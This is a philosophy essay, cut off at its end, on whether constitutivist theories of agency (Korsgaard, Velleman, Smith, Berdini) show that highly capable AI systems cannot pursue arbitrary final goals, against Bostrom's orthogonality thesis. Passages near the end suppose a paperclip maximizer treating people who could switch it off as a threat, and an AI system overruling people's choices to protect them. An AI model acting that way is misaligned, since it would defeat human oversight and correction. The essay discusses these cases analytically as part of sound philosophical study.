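# Degrees of Agency: Whether More Capable AI Systems Are More Fully Bound by the Standards of Agency

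## Constitutive standards, final goals and the argument that joins them

Constitutivism is the view in moral philosophy that some norms bind agents because of what it is to be an agent or to act. Several constitutivists add that agency comes in degrees, so that one being can be more fully an agent than another. The orthogonality thesis, which comes from writing about artificial intelligence (AI), is the claim that a system of more or less any level of intelligence could pursue more or less any goal, including pointless and wicked ones. The two ideas seem to conflict. If greater capability makes an AI system more fully an agent, and if the standards of agency rule out certain goals, then systems above some level of capability should be unable to pursue those goals. Whether this argument works depends partly on what agency is and partly on how AI systems develop.

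### Standards that come with being a kind of thing

A constitutive standard is a standard that applies to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. The usual example, from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution* (2009), is a house. A house needs a roof because without one it can't shelter anybody, and the only reason it should shelter anybody is that this is what a house is. As Silverstein (2016) explains her account in *Teleology and Normativity*, something counts as a house if and only if its parts fit together so that it can serve as a habitable shelter, and that same function determines what counts as a defect in it. A house that lets in the rain is therefore worse as a house. Fluorescent purple paint may make it ugly, but ugliness is a failing by some other standard.

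Most standards need outside support. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, gives the example of the speed limit. A driver who asks why she should keep to it will hear about fines and the danger to other people, and she can then ask why she should care about those. A constitutive standard, by contrast, gives these questions a place to stop. It appeals to moral philosophers mostly for this reason, since they have had trouble finding such a place.

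A thing can fall short of such a standard and still belong to its kind. Pauer-Studer (2017) notes in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* that a shabby house is still a house as long as it has some minimal structure of walls and roof. In a later paper, Korsgaard herself writes that an object must meet the standard "at least to some extent" to be the kind of object it is. So we can distinguish being bound by a standard from conforming to it. A standard *binds* a thing when it is correct to assess the thing by that standard, whatever the result. A thing *conforms* to a standard to the extent that it meets it. The standard of shelter binds the shabby house, which conforms to it poorly.

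### From houses to actions

Constitutivists think that action has standards of this sort. Katsafanas uses chess to show how this might work. In his definition, a type of activity has a *constitutive aim* when every instance has that aim and having it is part of what makes something an instance. Someone who moves the pieces legally without aiming for checkmate or even a draw isn't playing chess. If we also accept the modest principle that an activity's aim is a standard of success for it and gives reasons for action, then a chess player has a reason to make the rook move that brings checkmate closer.

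A chess player can always give up chess, and then she no longer has the reasons that came from its aim. She can't give up action in the same way, so if action as such had a constitutive aim, the reasons it generated would apply to every agent, whatever she wanted.

The hard part, as Katsafanas admits, is to find anything that robbing a convenience store, brushing one's teeth and listening to a concert have in common. Constitutivists disagree about this, which amounts to disagreeing about what agency is:

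- For Korsgaard, to act is to constitute oneself: the agent brings her competing impulses under a principle, so that what she does comes from her as a whole. The principle that fully unifies her is Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on principles one could will as laws for everyone.
- For David Velleman, action aims at self-understanding. An agent inclines towards what she can make sense of herself doing, such as fetching the coffee she wants, and away from pouring the pot down the sink.
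- For Michael Smith, an agent is something with the capacity to know the world it lives in and to realise there what it wants for its own sake. A good agent has that capacity to a high degree and uses it.

According to Garnett's review of *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard's version rests on the thought that anyone trying to act is necessarily trying to conform to the principles that make action possible, so those principles already apply to her.

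Constitutivists also differ over how much they hope to derive from agency. On the most modest version that Katsafanas describes, agency brings only the instrumental principle, under which agents must take the known and available means necessary for their ends. Korsgaard, at the other extreme, hopes to derive the core of modern morality. Velleman's view is between these two, with norms that "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it".

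### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and stated it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else.

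Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean instrumental reasoning, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The capability of an AI system is much the same thing, namely how well it predicts, plans and reaches goals across many tasks, whatever the goals are. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to require more. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be a superb planner and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

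The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an AI system whose only fundamental goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in its future light cone (roughly, the part of the universe its actions could ever affect). Bostrom's other examples are a system that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever. More intelligence would make the paperclip maximizer better at getting paperclips but, according to the orthogonality thesis, need not change its fundamental goal.

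The thesis is weaker than it is often taken to be. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since a very stupid system may lack the memory for very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only logical possibility, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent system a goal of their choice, or that all goals are equally likely to arise.

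### Reason as the servant of final goals

The thesis rests on David Hume's idea that reason serves our final goals and does not set them. Smith (2013) lays out the modern version in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*. On this view, someone acts when a final desire (a desire for something for its own sake) and a belief about how to bring that thing about together move her body. We can rationally criticize her belief if it doesn't fit the evidence. We can also criticize her desire for the means if it is too strong or too weak, given how much she wants the end and how likely the means is to achieve it.

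On Hume's view, final desires are not open to rational criticism. As Smith reads him, Hume thought that a reason is always a reason for taking something to be true, and a final desire, unlike a belief, doesn't represent the world as being a certain way, so it can't be true or false. Hume's notorious example is a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratch on his finger. He finds nothing in this preference contrary to reason if the person who has it has made no mistake of fact. The same would apply to a paperclip maximizer's final goal, even though the maximizer plans better than that person.

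Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, recalls the emotivists, who took moral judgements to express feelings and agreed with Hume about final desires. They held that once two parties share all the relevant facts and still want different things for their own sake, they can persuade each other only by non-rational means.

Hume also held that belief never motivates anyone without some desire. This is the view Bostrom cites. It blocks the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would form beliefs about what is good and that those beliefs would change what it wanted. Bostrom adds that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume being right.

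Constitutivism threatens the claim about criticism. If certain standards bind an agent whatever it wants, then we can judge its final goals by those standards and not only by its other desires. Smith (2013) presents the promise of constitutivism as an argument that anyone who could respond rationally to her situation, and did so, would choose the moral course. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) again appeals to the nature of agency to explain how anyone could use reason to criticise a final desire.

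But a goal that is open to criticism is still a possible goal. Even if Hume was wrong, and it is irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger, someone could still have that preference. Showing that a defective goal is impossible takes further premises, including premises about degrees of agency.

### The argument in six steps

1. Constitutive standards bind agents.
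2. Agency comes in degrees.
3. More capable systems are more fully agents.
4. Constitutive standards bind fuller agents more fully, or fuller agents conform to them better.
5. Constitutive standards exclude some final goals.
6. So at high capability not every final goal is possible.

Steps 1 and 2 together make up what one might call gradualist constitutivism (some authors say "scalar").

The conclusion in step 6 depends on how we read the "or" in step 4. Suppose that constitutive standards bind a superintelligent paperclip maximizer more strictly than they bind a person, and that nothing else follows from its being a fuller agent. Then the system is more seriously at fault than a person with the same goal would be, but it still makes paperclips. Step 6 requires the other reading, on which fuller agents conform better to the standards. It also requires that this conformity extend to final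 goals, since a system might improve by some standards of agency but not by the ones that exclude paperclips.

Step 6 is also less damaging to Bostrom than it first appears. He qualifies his thesis twice with "more or less", and he already allows a few peculiar exceptions, such as the mind that wants to be stupid. The argument counts against him only if it rules out some of the goals that people worry about.

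### Who denies which step

David Enoch denies step 1. He imagines a *shmagent*, a being much like an agent that does not care about counting as one. When told that nothing can act without aiming at self-constitution, the shmagent answers that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". The rules of chess bind only those who have a reason to play, and Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that nobody can ask for a reason to enter agency from outside it, because asking for reasons is already an exercise of agency. He grants that beings wholly indifferent to agency could exist but says they couldn't press the objection in an argument, which an AI system of that kind would have no need to do.

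One objection to step 2 draws on Aristotle. Korsgaard writes that action "is an idea that admits of degrees", and Silverstein compares this with a passage of the *Categories* which says that one man is never more a man than another, though one pale thing can be paler than another. Someone could argue that being an agent is like being a man in this respect, so that anything that met some minimum would be as fully an agent as any other.

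Those who deny step 3 think that a system can become very good at bringing about outcomes without becoming more of an agent. Bostrom leaves room for this view by allowing that a system of arbitrarily high intelligence might be so alien in its makeup that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. He offers "optimization process" as a more neutral name for such a system. He also notes that a flawless instrumental reasoner could lack some other faculty that full rationality requires. If full agency requires that faculty too, capability could rise indefinitely without the system becoming a full agent. On Smith's account, by contrast, being an agent is a matter of knowing the world and getting what one wants in it, so step 3 can look close to a truism.

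Anyone who thinks a standard binds everything of its kind equally, a hovel as much as a palace, will object to Step 4. Silverstein makes a related complaint against Korsgaard, that if a bad action is to that extent less of an action, the standard for actions binds it less, and so criticism has the least force against the worst actions. He counts this against her theory, though he reports that she accepts the result.

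Constitutivists disagree about step 5. If the instrumental principle is the only standard that comes with agency, the paperclip maximizer meets it very well. Sharon Street argues from the nature of valuing that agents are committed to making their values cohere, but not to any particular value, so a coherent devotion to paperclips would seem to meet this standard too. Pauer-Studer raises the same difficulty for Korsgaard's standard of unity, because people who pursue evil ends often plan with great care and may be as unified as anyone.

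Korsgaard and Smith both accept step 5, and they need an account of agency substantive enough to exclude the goals in question. The risk, which Katsafanas illustrates with driving, is that the account will assume what it is meant to show. If driving is defined as operating a vehicle in obedience to the traffic laws, it follows that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition already requires drivers to obey those laws.

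Bostrom rejects the conclusion and needs only one of these denials to succeed. Others accept the conclusion without relying on the steps. They hold that a sufficiently intelligent system would come to know what is good and that this knowledge would motivate it, which is the objection that Hume's view of motivation blocks.

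## How constitutivists grade agency

The second step of the argument, that agency comes in degrees, is unclear until we specify what varies. For Korsgaard it is unity, for Smith it is capacity, and Velleman's theory suggests it is self-understanding. An AI system could do well by one of these measures and badly by another, so the claim that more capable systems are more fully agents means something different under each theory.

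### Why an action must come from the whole person

Korsgaard's theory of degrees of agency starts from the question of what distinguishes something a person does, such as apologising, from something that happens in her, such as blushing. Chapter 8 of *Self-Constitution* closes with a part on degrees of action, but she had already made much of the argument in a 1999 paper, *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (reprinted 2008), translated into Spanish as *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant* (2022).

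She argues against a familiar picture in which reason and passion are two forces fighting for control of a person. If an action is just whatever the winning force produces, it is hard to see how it differs from an involuntary reaction such as a blush. If the person instead chooses which force to follow, we need to know who this person is and on what principle she chooses. A person who compares the merits of reason and passion is already on the side of reason, since comparing merits is what reason does. It is then hard to explain how she could ever choose passion.

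Korsgaard concludes that an action needs an author, and that the author has to be the person as a whole. Suppose you want to do A and want to do B, but can't do both, and you choose A because you have a principle that favours it. You have to regard this principle as your own, as representing you. Otherwise it is only a third force in you, added to the desire for A, and you are observing the conflict rather than deciding it.

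The principle must also be universal. If you took your reason to hold only for this occasion, with no implications for any other, nothing in you would be distinct from the impulse of the moment. There would be a series of unrelated impulses, and no one who had them. Korsgaard puts this case at the bottom of her scale and thinks it doesn't count as willing at all.

Universality in this sense is a weaker requirement than it seems. Even someone who does whatever she feels like, because she feels like it, has a universal principle. A principle can be very specific, and you can expect to meet exceptions, as long as you revise it each time you do. For example, wanting to be a doctor looks like a good enough reason to become one until you imagine everybody doing it. You then see that your reason was incomplete, because it also depends on society needing doctors.

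Pauer-Studer describes the roles of Kant's two main principles in this theory. An agent makes herself a cause by following the hypothetical imperative, which requires her to take the means to her ends, and she ensures that the cause is *herself* by following the categorical imperative. An AI system that is extremely good at finding means has gone a long way towards making itself a cause, but it might still not ensure that the cause is *itself*.

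### The city and the soul

Korsgaard takes her model of unity from Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates compares the soul to a city. Early in the book he argues with Thrasymachus, who admires tyrants and thinks that the more unjust a man is, the better he lives. Socrates points out that a gang of robbers couldn't pull off a robbery if they were unjust to one another. He infers that injustice has the same effect within a single soul, so that a completely unjust person can't achieve anything. But, as Korsgaard remarks, we see unjust people getting things done everywhere.

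Plato's city has three classes. Rulers make the laws, a combined army and police force carries them out, and farmers, craftsmen and merchants supply what the city needs. The soul has three matching parts: reason, spirit (the source of anger and indignation) and appetite. On Korsgaard's reading, appetite proposes an action, such as having a drink, and reason decides whether to do it. Spirit then carries out the decision, even when pleasure, pain or fear gets in the way.

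A city's constitution assigns the same three jobs, which lets a large number of people act as one. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if the Spartan was a soldier acting on the rulers' orders. On this reading, injustice is taking over somebody else's job, as when a president starts a war that only congress may approve. If all the classes fight for control, the result is civil war, and the city no longer acts, though its factions still do.

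If only a perfectly unified soul could act, nobody could act badly. So Korsgaard needs a condition between perfect justice and civil war. Such conditions are common in politics. For example, when a legislature passes an unjust law by the correct procedure, the city has still acted, though under a bad law.

Korsgaard's example of the same thing in a person is Harriet, whom she models on Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet is a free adult with ordinary powers of reflection, but she settles every important question by asking Emma what to do. Harriet still chooses her actions, so Emma doesn't cause them, but Harriet's self-government is defective because she lets Emma choose the principles she acts on. Korsgaard thinks Kant's selfish person treats his desires much as Harriet treats Emma, following them without enough thought. By this standard, an AI assistant that simply did whatever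 its user asked would be a poor agent, even if it carried out the requests skilfully.

### Five constitutions

Plato describes one good constitution and four bad ones, each worse than the last, and pairs each with a kind of soul. In Korsgaard they become a ranking of how well people govern themselves:

1. In the aristocratic soul, reason rules for the good of the whole. Such a person remains in charge of herself in all circumstances, even under torture.
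2. The timocratic soul lives by honour. It divides against itself when the right thing to do looks dishonourable, for instance when a man fighting for his city ought to surrender for the city's sake.
3. The oligarchic soul lives by prudence and cares about money. It holds down its wasteful desires only because they don't pay, and a strong enough temptation can set them loose.
4. The democratic soul lets its desires take turns, as if it were drawing lots. Its life hangs together only if its desires happen to.
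5. The tyrannical soul is the slave of a single obsession.

Korsgaard illustrates the democratic soul with a student called Jeremy. He sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. The walk takes him towards a bookshop, but before he can look at the book in the window, a friend invites him for a beer. The noise of the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, and now his head hurts too much to study. Acting on each impulse stops him from satisfying the one before it. Korsgaard says that a democratic life needn't go this badly, but that only luck prevents it.

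The range of circumstances in which the soul would hold together shrinks from the first soul to the fourth. Oddly, this means two people could behave identically all their lives and still differ in how fully they were agents, because one of them would have given in to a temptation that never came.

Korsgaard argues that people can turn out to be oligarchs but can't choose to be. The choice might seem reasonable, since an oligarch holds together most of the time and also saves a lot of money. But if you decide in advance to be someone who will fall apart under pressure, you commit yourself to your own unity only on certain conditions, and if you do fall apart, there is nobody left who has kept the commitment.

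Even if Korsgaard is right, her point is about what an agent can aim at, and it doesn't show that a lucky oligarch acts any less fully on an ordinary day. Nor does a rational egoist, who pursues her own interests efficiently over her whole life, seem at all likely to fall apart. Several people put this case to Korsgaard, who concedes that her own remarks about prudence suggest the same thing. Her answer depends on whether anyone can state a coherent principle of egoism, a question she leaves to another paper.

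### The tyrant and the paperclip maximizer

The tyrannical soul doesn't fit the pattern. It arises from the chaos of democratic life, but its ruling desire restores order. If the ranking measured only how unified a soul is and how reliably it stays that way, the tyrant might belong near the top. So might the paperclip maximizer, since everything it does also serves one end.

Korsgaard sees the problem, and says in a footnote that the tyrant's flaw is not that his unity depends on circumstances. Plato thought of tyranny as a kind of madness, and she imagines that the tyrant relates to his obsession as a psychotic relates to a delusion. He can organise everything else around it, but only by losing his grip on the world. She calls this a sketch, and says that a complete argument would have to explain why a person can't successfully unify himself under such a rule.

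The sketch doesn't transfer well to a maximizer. A delusion is a false belief, and someone who clings to it has to distort his other beliefs to protect it. A final goal isn't a belief, so a maximizer can keep its goal without distorting its beliefs. A system whose final goal is to make paperclips has strong reason to see the world accurately, because mistakes would leave it with fewer paperclips.

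Plato's tyrant is also miserable, full of regret and hardly ever able to do what he really wants, because his ruling desire has enslaved the rest of him. But a system built around one goal from the start might have no other desires to enslave, so the argument from civil war, which depends on there being factions, may not apply to it.

Critics make a similar complaint about the theory's account of human agents. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that Korsgaard can't adequately account for evil actions or evil people. He thinks anyone who wants to keep self-constitution at the centre of agency must give up the parts of Korsgaard's theory that come from Plato and Kant.

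Pauer-Studer also doubts that evil people are badly unified, but she proposes a different remedy, which is to tie the categorical imperative to the practice of morality rather than to agency as such. A chess player who once moves a pawn sideways has made a mistake, but if she keeps doing it, her opponent will eventually conclude that she has stopped playing chess. Likewise, someone who rejects morality outright may lose her identity as a *moral* agent while remaining an agent. On this view, a system's wickedness would not lower its degree of agency.

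A defender of Korsgaard could appeal to authorship instead of stability. Ruling is the job of reason, not of an obsession, so what the tyrant does comes from his obsession and not from him. This reply seems better, but it assumes that the tyrant has a self apart from the obsession. A human tyrant had a life before it and has other desires that it overrides. The same may not be true of an AI system with a single goal.

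Korsgaard also intends the argument from unity to show only that action must have a certain form. Deriving the content of ordinary morality from that form takes a further argument, which she thinks is defensible but doesn't attempt in the paper. The maximizer therefore looks like an effective agent if unity is the only standard, and anyone who wants to rank it low needs some other ground.

### Animals and people

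One possible ground for grading agency is Korsgaard's distinction between animal action and self-conscious action. She holds that animals do act, and a part of *Self-Constitution* covers non-rational action. When a cat chases a mouse, its instincts determine what it responds to and how. Because those instincts make up the cat's nature, the movement comes from the cat as a whole and is more than an event in its body.

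A human being is aware of the pull of a desire and can ask whether to act on it. Her desires then become proposals, and she needs some principle for deciding whether to accept them. Korsgaard calls this change an expulsion from the garden, after the story of Eden.

She treats the difference between a cat and a person as one of kind. A cat may well be more unified than most people, because instinct gives it the unity that a person has to achieve by deciding. The ranking from the aristocratic soul to the tyrant applies only to self-conscious beings, who have to achieve their unity and can therefore fail at it.

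Before asking how unified an AI system is, we would have to ask whether it can question its own goals. Better planning doesn't show that it can. A system might represent its goal accurately because it needs to predict what it will do next year, without ever treating the goal as a proposal it could reject. It would then be more like a very clever animal than like Plato's tyrant, and its unity would not be defective.

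A system that asked whether paperclips were worth making, and concluded that they were on a principle it was prepared to apply in every case, would be much closer to the tyrant. This case is harder for Korsgaard because the system is self-conscious and fully unified but still makes paperclips.

### Velleman on making sense of oneself

Velleman starts from a worry similar to Korsgaard's about the standard theory of action, which holds that an action is a movement caused by desire and belief. *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed* (Berdini 2017) cites him among the critics who think that the agent disappears from this theory and becomes merely the place where these causes operate.

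In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper and they part in anger. Later he realises that over the previous weeks his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship. His desires and beliefs produced an intention, and the intention produced his nasty tone, as the standard theory requires. But the man himself took no part in this process. Velleman concludes that the standard theory describes only a defective sort of action, the sort we perform halfheartedly or unwittingly.

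To get from there to full action, he adds a motive that can play the role of the agent. In his later work, this motive is the aim of self-understanding. People can satisfy it by observing what they do and explaining it afterwards, but it is easier to do what they could already explain. The aim therefore gives them a further motive to do whatever makes the most sense, given their desires, habits and self-image. Someone who thinks of herself as punctual has a reason to leave on time besides her wish to please the host, because being late would puzzle her.

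Success at this varies in two ways. An action can make more or less sense to the person performing it, and the aim of making sense can play a larger or smaller part in producing it. That aim plays almost no part when she drums her fingers on the table, but a large part when she resigns from a job after months of thought. The quarrel with the friend ranks low in both ways.

For Velleman, a system is an agent only if the aim of understanding itself helps steer its behaviour. A paperclip maximizer should find itself very easy to understand, since one goal explains everything it does. But that isn't enough to make it an agent, because a system could plan very well without aiming to understand itself.

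If we gave a paperclip-maximizing AI the aim of doing what makes sense to it, the plan that makes the most paperclips would also make the most sense to it, so the new aim would never conflict with its original goal. It could score very highly on Velleman's scale without giving up that goal.

### Disorders of agency

Federica Berdini accepts that agency comes in degrees but thinks that Korsgaard measures it by the wrong norms. In *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* (2019), she uses cases of disorders of agency, drawing on Hanna Pickard's work on people with addictions and personality disorders, whose problems show largely in what they do. Berdini argues that the agency of the people in her cases is not diminished, even when their individual actions do not show the consistency, reflection and unity that Korsgaard requires, and are often immoral as well.

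Some of the support for this comes from clinical practice. On Pickard's model of "responsibility without blame", a clinician holds a patient answerable for harmful behaviour because the patient has some control over it, but doesn't condemn her for it. This would be a strange way to treat someone who hadn't acted. Berdini concludes that Korsgaard's norms seem neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining such cases. Berdini also considers people whose social situation displaces or distorts their agency.

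Korsgaard already allows that a disunified person acts, though defectively, so the fact that these people act is not a counterexample. The objection has to be that being less unified does not make them any less agents. Korsgaard could reply that a person can be fully answerable for a defective action, just as a builder is fully answerable for a house that leaks. On this reply, answerability is evidence that someone is an agent, but weaker evidence of how fully she is one.

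Like Korsgaard, Berdini thinks agency comes in degrees, but she wants to take the idea much further and gives a different account of what agency is. Her thesis proposes an "interactionist and scalar approach", which has to treat agency as a matter of degree and as a relation between people, and has to be sensitive to context. On this view, an agent is someone whom others can hold answerable, and their recognition helps to make her one.

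Agency therefore has more than one kind of norm. Berdini distinguishes norms that don't depend on any practice from norms that social life generates, and holds that human agency necessarily involves some of the social ones. Her model for these is the theory of speech acts, which studies how people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" takes on an obligation, which is possible only because other people understand what promising is and hold her to it.

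It seems to follow that a person's degree of agency could change without any change in her, just because the people around her started or stopped treating her actions as her own. This is hard to accept in extreme cases. A castaway whom everyone has forgotten still builds her shelter and lights her fires, and she seems no less an agent in doing so than she would be in company. Berdini can reply that the castaway learned to be an agent among other people, but then recognition matters more to how agency arises than to how much of it someone has at a given moment.

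Berdini writes about human beings, but if we extend her view to AI systems, a system would become more of an agent by taking part in practices of promising, explaining and answering for what it does. Greater capability would increase its agency only by helping it take part in these practices, so a powerful system that nobody could hold accountable would have a low degree of agency.

The table sets these measures side by side, with Smith's for comparison.

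| Author | What comes in degrees | What would raise an AI system's score |
|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | The unity of a self-conscious agent, judged by the circumstances in which it would hold together | Being able to question its own goals, which is a difference in kind; after that, acting on principles of its own that survive pressure |
| Velleman | How much sense an agent's behaviour makes to it, and how far the aim of making sense produces that behaviour | A more accurate picture of itself that helps to decide what it does |
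| Smith | The capacities to know the world and to realise in it what one wants for its own sake | Better knowledge, and more success in getting what it wants |
| Berdini | An agent's standing in social practices, alongside norms that don't depend on any practice | Answering to others for what it does, and their recognising it as the one who did it |

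## The view that greater capability is fuller agency

Michael Smith grades agents by how well they know the world and how well they get what they want in it, so on his theory an AI system seems to become more of an agent by becoming more capable. He also argues that an agent at the top of this scale would want certain things for their own sake and would let nothing else take priority over them. If he is right about both, he has established much of what steps 3 to 5 claim. In these papers he writes about agents in general and doesn't mention AI, so applying his theory to AI systems extends it, and he might not accept the results.

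### Kinds that come with a ranking

Smith starts from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's observation that, for some kinds of thing, knowing what the kind is tells you what a good one would be like. Thomson calls these *goodness-fixing kinds*. Smith gives the example of a toaster, which is a device for warming and browning bread so that people can enjoy eating it. A good toaster therefore does this without burning the bread. Pebbles, smudges and clouds are not goodness-fixing kinds, because no pebble is better than another at being a pebble.

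Burglars are a goodness-fixing kind too. A good burglar reliably breaks in, steals things and doesn't get caught. Being good of one's kind is therefore not the same as being morally good. Smith has to show that agents are not like burglars in this respect, because if they are, an excellent agent could treat other people appallingly.

Smith (2018), in *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge*, uses hearts to explain how the ranking works. The function of a heart is to pump an adequate supply of blood around the body, so we can rank hearts from those that do this to those that utterly fail. A doctor who calls a heart defective is describing its place in this ranking, and she needs no values beyond the facts about what hearts do.

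Agents can be ranked in the same way, by the two capacities in Smith's definition of a good agent, which are the capacity to know the world and the capacity to realise one's final desires in it. Knowledge matters because someone with false beliefs about how to get what he wants will usually not get it. Smith holds that this standard applies to every rational agent, human or not. He puts beings that are "barely agents at all" at the bottom of the ranking. By 2024 he was placing magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects low in the ranking, as creatures whose behaviour is just complex enough for us to explain it by desires and beliefs.

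An agent's degree of agency also depends on what it would do in situations that never arise. Smith imagines John, who wants to get stronger and believes that lifting weights and swimming would both work. If John forms a desire only to lift weights, he is instrumentally rational to some degree. He is more so if he is also ready to swim if weights are unavailable, and still more so if he would plan equally well for a very different end, such as knowledge.

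This is very close to what capability means for an AI system. Prediction is a way of knowing the world, and planning and reaching goals are ways of realising desires in it. The requirement that a capable system do well across many tasks also has a counterpart in John's case. Smith would give a low rank to a system that was superb at making paperclips but would be hopeless if it wanted anything else, for much the same reason that an AI researcher would call it narrow.

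Smith counts an agent's success in satisfying its final desires, the things it wants for their own sake, whereas most tests of AI systems measure success at tasks the testers chose. A system could do very well on these tests without wanting the results, and perhaps without wanting anything. Its high score would show only that it has abilities an agent could use. So Smith's theory supports step 3 only for systems that have final desires. The paperclip maximizer is stipulated to have one, and for such a system step 3 is nearly a truism.

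### The desires of an ideal agent

None of this conflicts with Hume yet. Smith then calls the best possible member of a kind *ideal*. An agent's ideal counterpart is the agent herself as she would be if she had both capacities to the maximum and used them. Smith defines an outcome as finally good relative to the agent if and only if her ideal counterpart wants it for its own sake. He then proposes that anything that supports the belief that an outcome is good is also a reason to want it. He can therefore keep Hume's view of what a reason is and still hold that there are reasons for final desires.

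But if being ideal only requires having the two capacities, the agent's ideal counterpart wants whatever the agent already wants. Smith says that, for all he has shown so far, having fun by torturing babies may be good relative to some man. By the same reasoning, paperclips would be good relative to the maximizer.

Smith answers this point by arguing that the two capacities can conflict. A woman might want, for its own sake, to believe that her late father was honest. Her ideal counterpart realises her desires, so the counterpart must believe this whether or not it is true. But the counterpart also knows the world, so her belief must depend on whether it is true. She can't meet both requirements. The conflict remains even if the father was honest, because each capacity must be robust, meaning that it must also work in circumstances other than the actual ones. Hume sets no limits on what an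 ideal agent may want, so he has to allow this case.

A follower of Hume could reply that we should score the two capacities separately and accept that an ideal agent's mind is full of tension, since a higher score on one can mean a lower score on the other. Smith thinks this is the best reply, but he would accept it only if nothing we could add to the agent's psychology would reduce the tension, because a more coherent mind is to that extent more ideal.

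Smith thinks a further desire would solve the problem. Suppose every ideal agent has a final desire not to interfere, now, with her own capacity to know the world, and that this desire is *dominant*, meaning it overrides any desires peculiar to her. The daughter then most wants not to interfere with her own inquiries, so she does what she most wants when she finds out the truth about her father, whatever it is. Smith presents this as an inference to the best explanation, arguing that the constitutivist can think of no other psychological state that would solve the problem as well.

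Smith then extends the argument to the future. Smith thinks that someone who wants to believe something next year regardless of the evidence falls as far short of the ideal as someone who wants to do so now, so an agent who is ideal now must also be set up to be ideal later. Such an agent wants to avoid interfering with her later inquiries and to make sure that she will still be able to inquire. She wants the same for her capacity to realise her desires. One of Smith's less than ideal agents wants a certain future outcome whether or not she will still want it then, and sets traps for her future self in case she changes her mind.

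Finally, Smith extends these desires to other people. An agent directly controls only her present beliefs and desires, but she can influence both her own future ones and other people's. Smith thinks it would be ad hoc for her to care about her own future ones and not other people's. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis 2016) finds two further considerations in Smith's other papers. One is that an agent relies on other people not to interfere with her, just as she relies on her past self, so treating the two differently would be arbitrary. The other is that her reasons for wanting to keep these capacities would remain even if she changed so much that she was no longer the same person.

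So ideal agents all share two dominant desires: to do what they can to ensure that others have the two capacities, and not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Smith thinks these desires obviously resemble ordinary morality. A young man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema, then doesn't go because he doesn't feel like it, has interfered with her by giving her a false belief and wasting her evening. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless and that outsiders can never be trusted has failed to help her.

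The two desires can conflict. In Davis's example, someone is about to take a drug that may damage her rational capacities. Stopping her would interfere, but letting her take it would fail to help her. Davis argues that Smith's theory supports at least a presumption against interfering. The same question would arise for an AI system with both desires, with far more at stake. If it put helping first, it might constantly overrule people's choices to protect their capacities.

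### Missiles, peaches and other people

Bukoski (2016) objects in *A Critique of Smith’s Constitutivism* that the derivation depends on two assumptions Smith hasn't justified. Lindeman sets out these assumptions in *Functional Constitutivism’s Misunderstood Resources* and answers the objection on Smith's behalf.

The first assumption is that an ideal agent has whatever it takes to stay ideal, as far as that is up to her. Without this assumption, the fact that someone will function badly next year would not count against her today. But many things with a function aren't meant to last. Bukoski points out that a good missile destroys itself, and he suspects that Smith treats agents differently from missiles only because this makes it easier to derive morality.

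Lindeman replies that every capacity has to last until it has done its job. A missile's heat-seeking capacity must work until the missile reaches the target, while an agent's capacities have to last indefinitely because their job never ends. She draws on Kieran Setiya's distinction between activities one can complete, such as telling a joke, and activities one can only stop, such as spending time with friends. Lindeman argues that realising one's desires is the second kind of activity. A desire to eat a peach is over once you have eaten the peach, but our fundamental desires are for things like caring for our family and staying healthy, which we never complete.

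This fits the paperclip maximizer, which always has more paperclips to make, but it fits less well with a system whose only final desire is that there be exactly a million paperclips on Friday. After Friday, the system has no use for its capacities and could delete itself, as the missile does. Lindeman can say that the function belongs to agents as a kind. That function is to realise whatever desires they have, and it never ends. Her answer is consistent, but it implies that the system is defective if it neglects capacities it will never need again.

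The other assumption is that an agent's relation to other people is like her relation to her future self in every way that matters to the argument. Bukoski finds this either unmotivated or question-begging. Lindeman thinks Smith needs only two more specific similarities. The first is that an agent can influence both her future self and other people but directly control neither. The second is that she depends on other people, as she depends on her past self, to supply the resources she uses and not get in her way. So she can damage her own future capacities by damaging someone she will later depend on.

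You will probably never depend on most of the people alive today. Lindeman answers that staying ideal requires being ready for anything you might need, however unlikely, and that in principle you might come to depend on anybody. She notes in a footnote that helping someone may also equip him to hinder you later, and that Smith has to explain why this doesn't count as undermining yourself.

The difficulty is much worse for a paperclip maximizer, because people could use the capacities it protected to switch it off. If it must help people merely because it might need them, then the mere possibility that they will stop it seems enough to require the opposite. Lindeman suggests that the words "insofar as possible" in the requirement might cover such cases, but she doesn't develop the suggestion. I think the derivation is weakest here when applied to AI, because an appeal to mutual dependence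 has least force with a system that can do almost everything for itself.

### Robustness as the test

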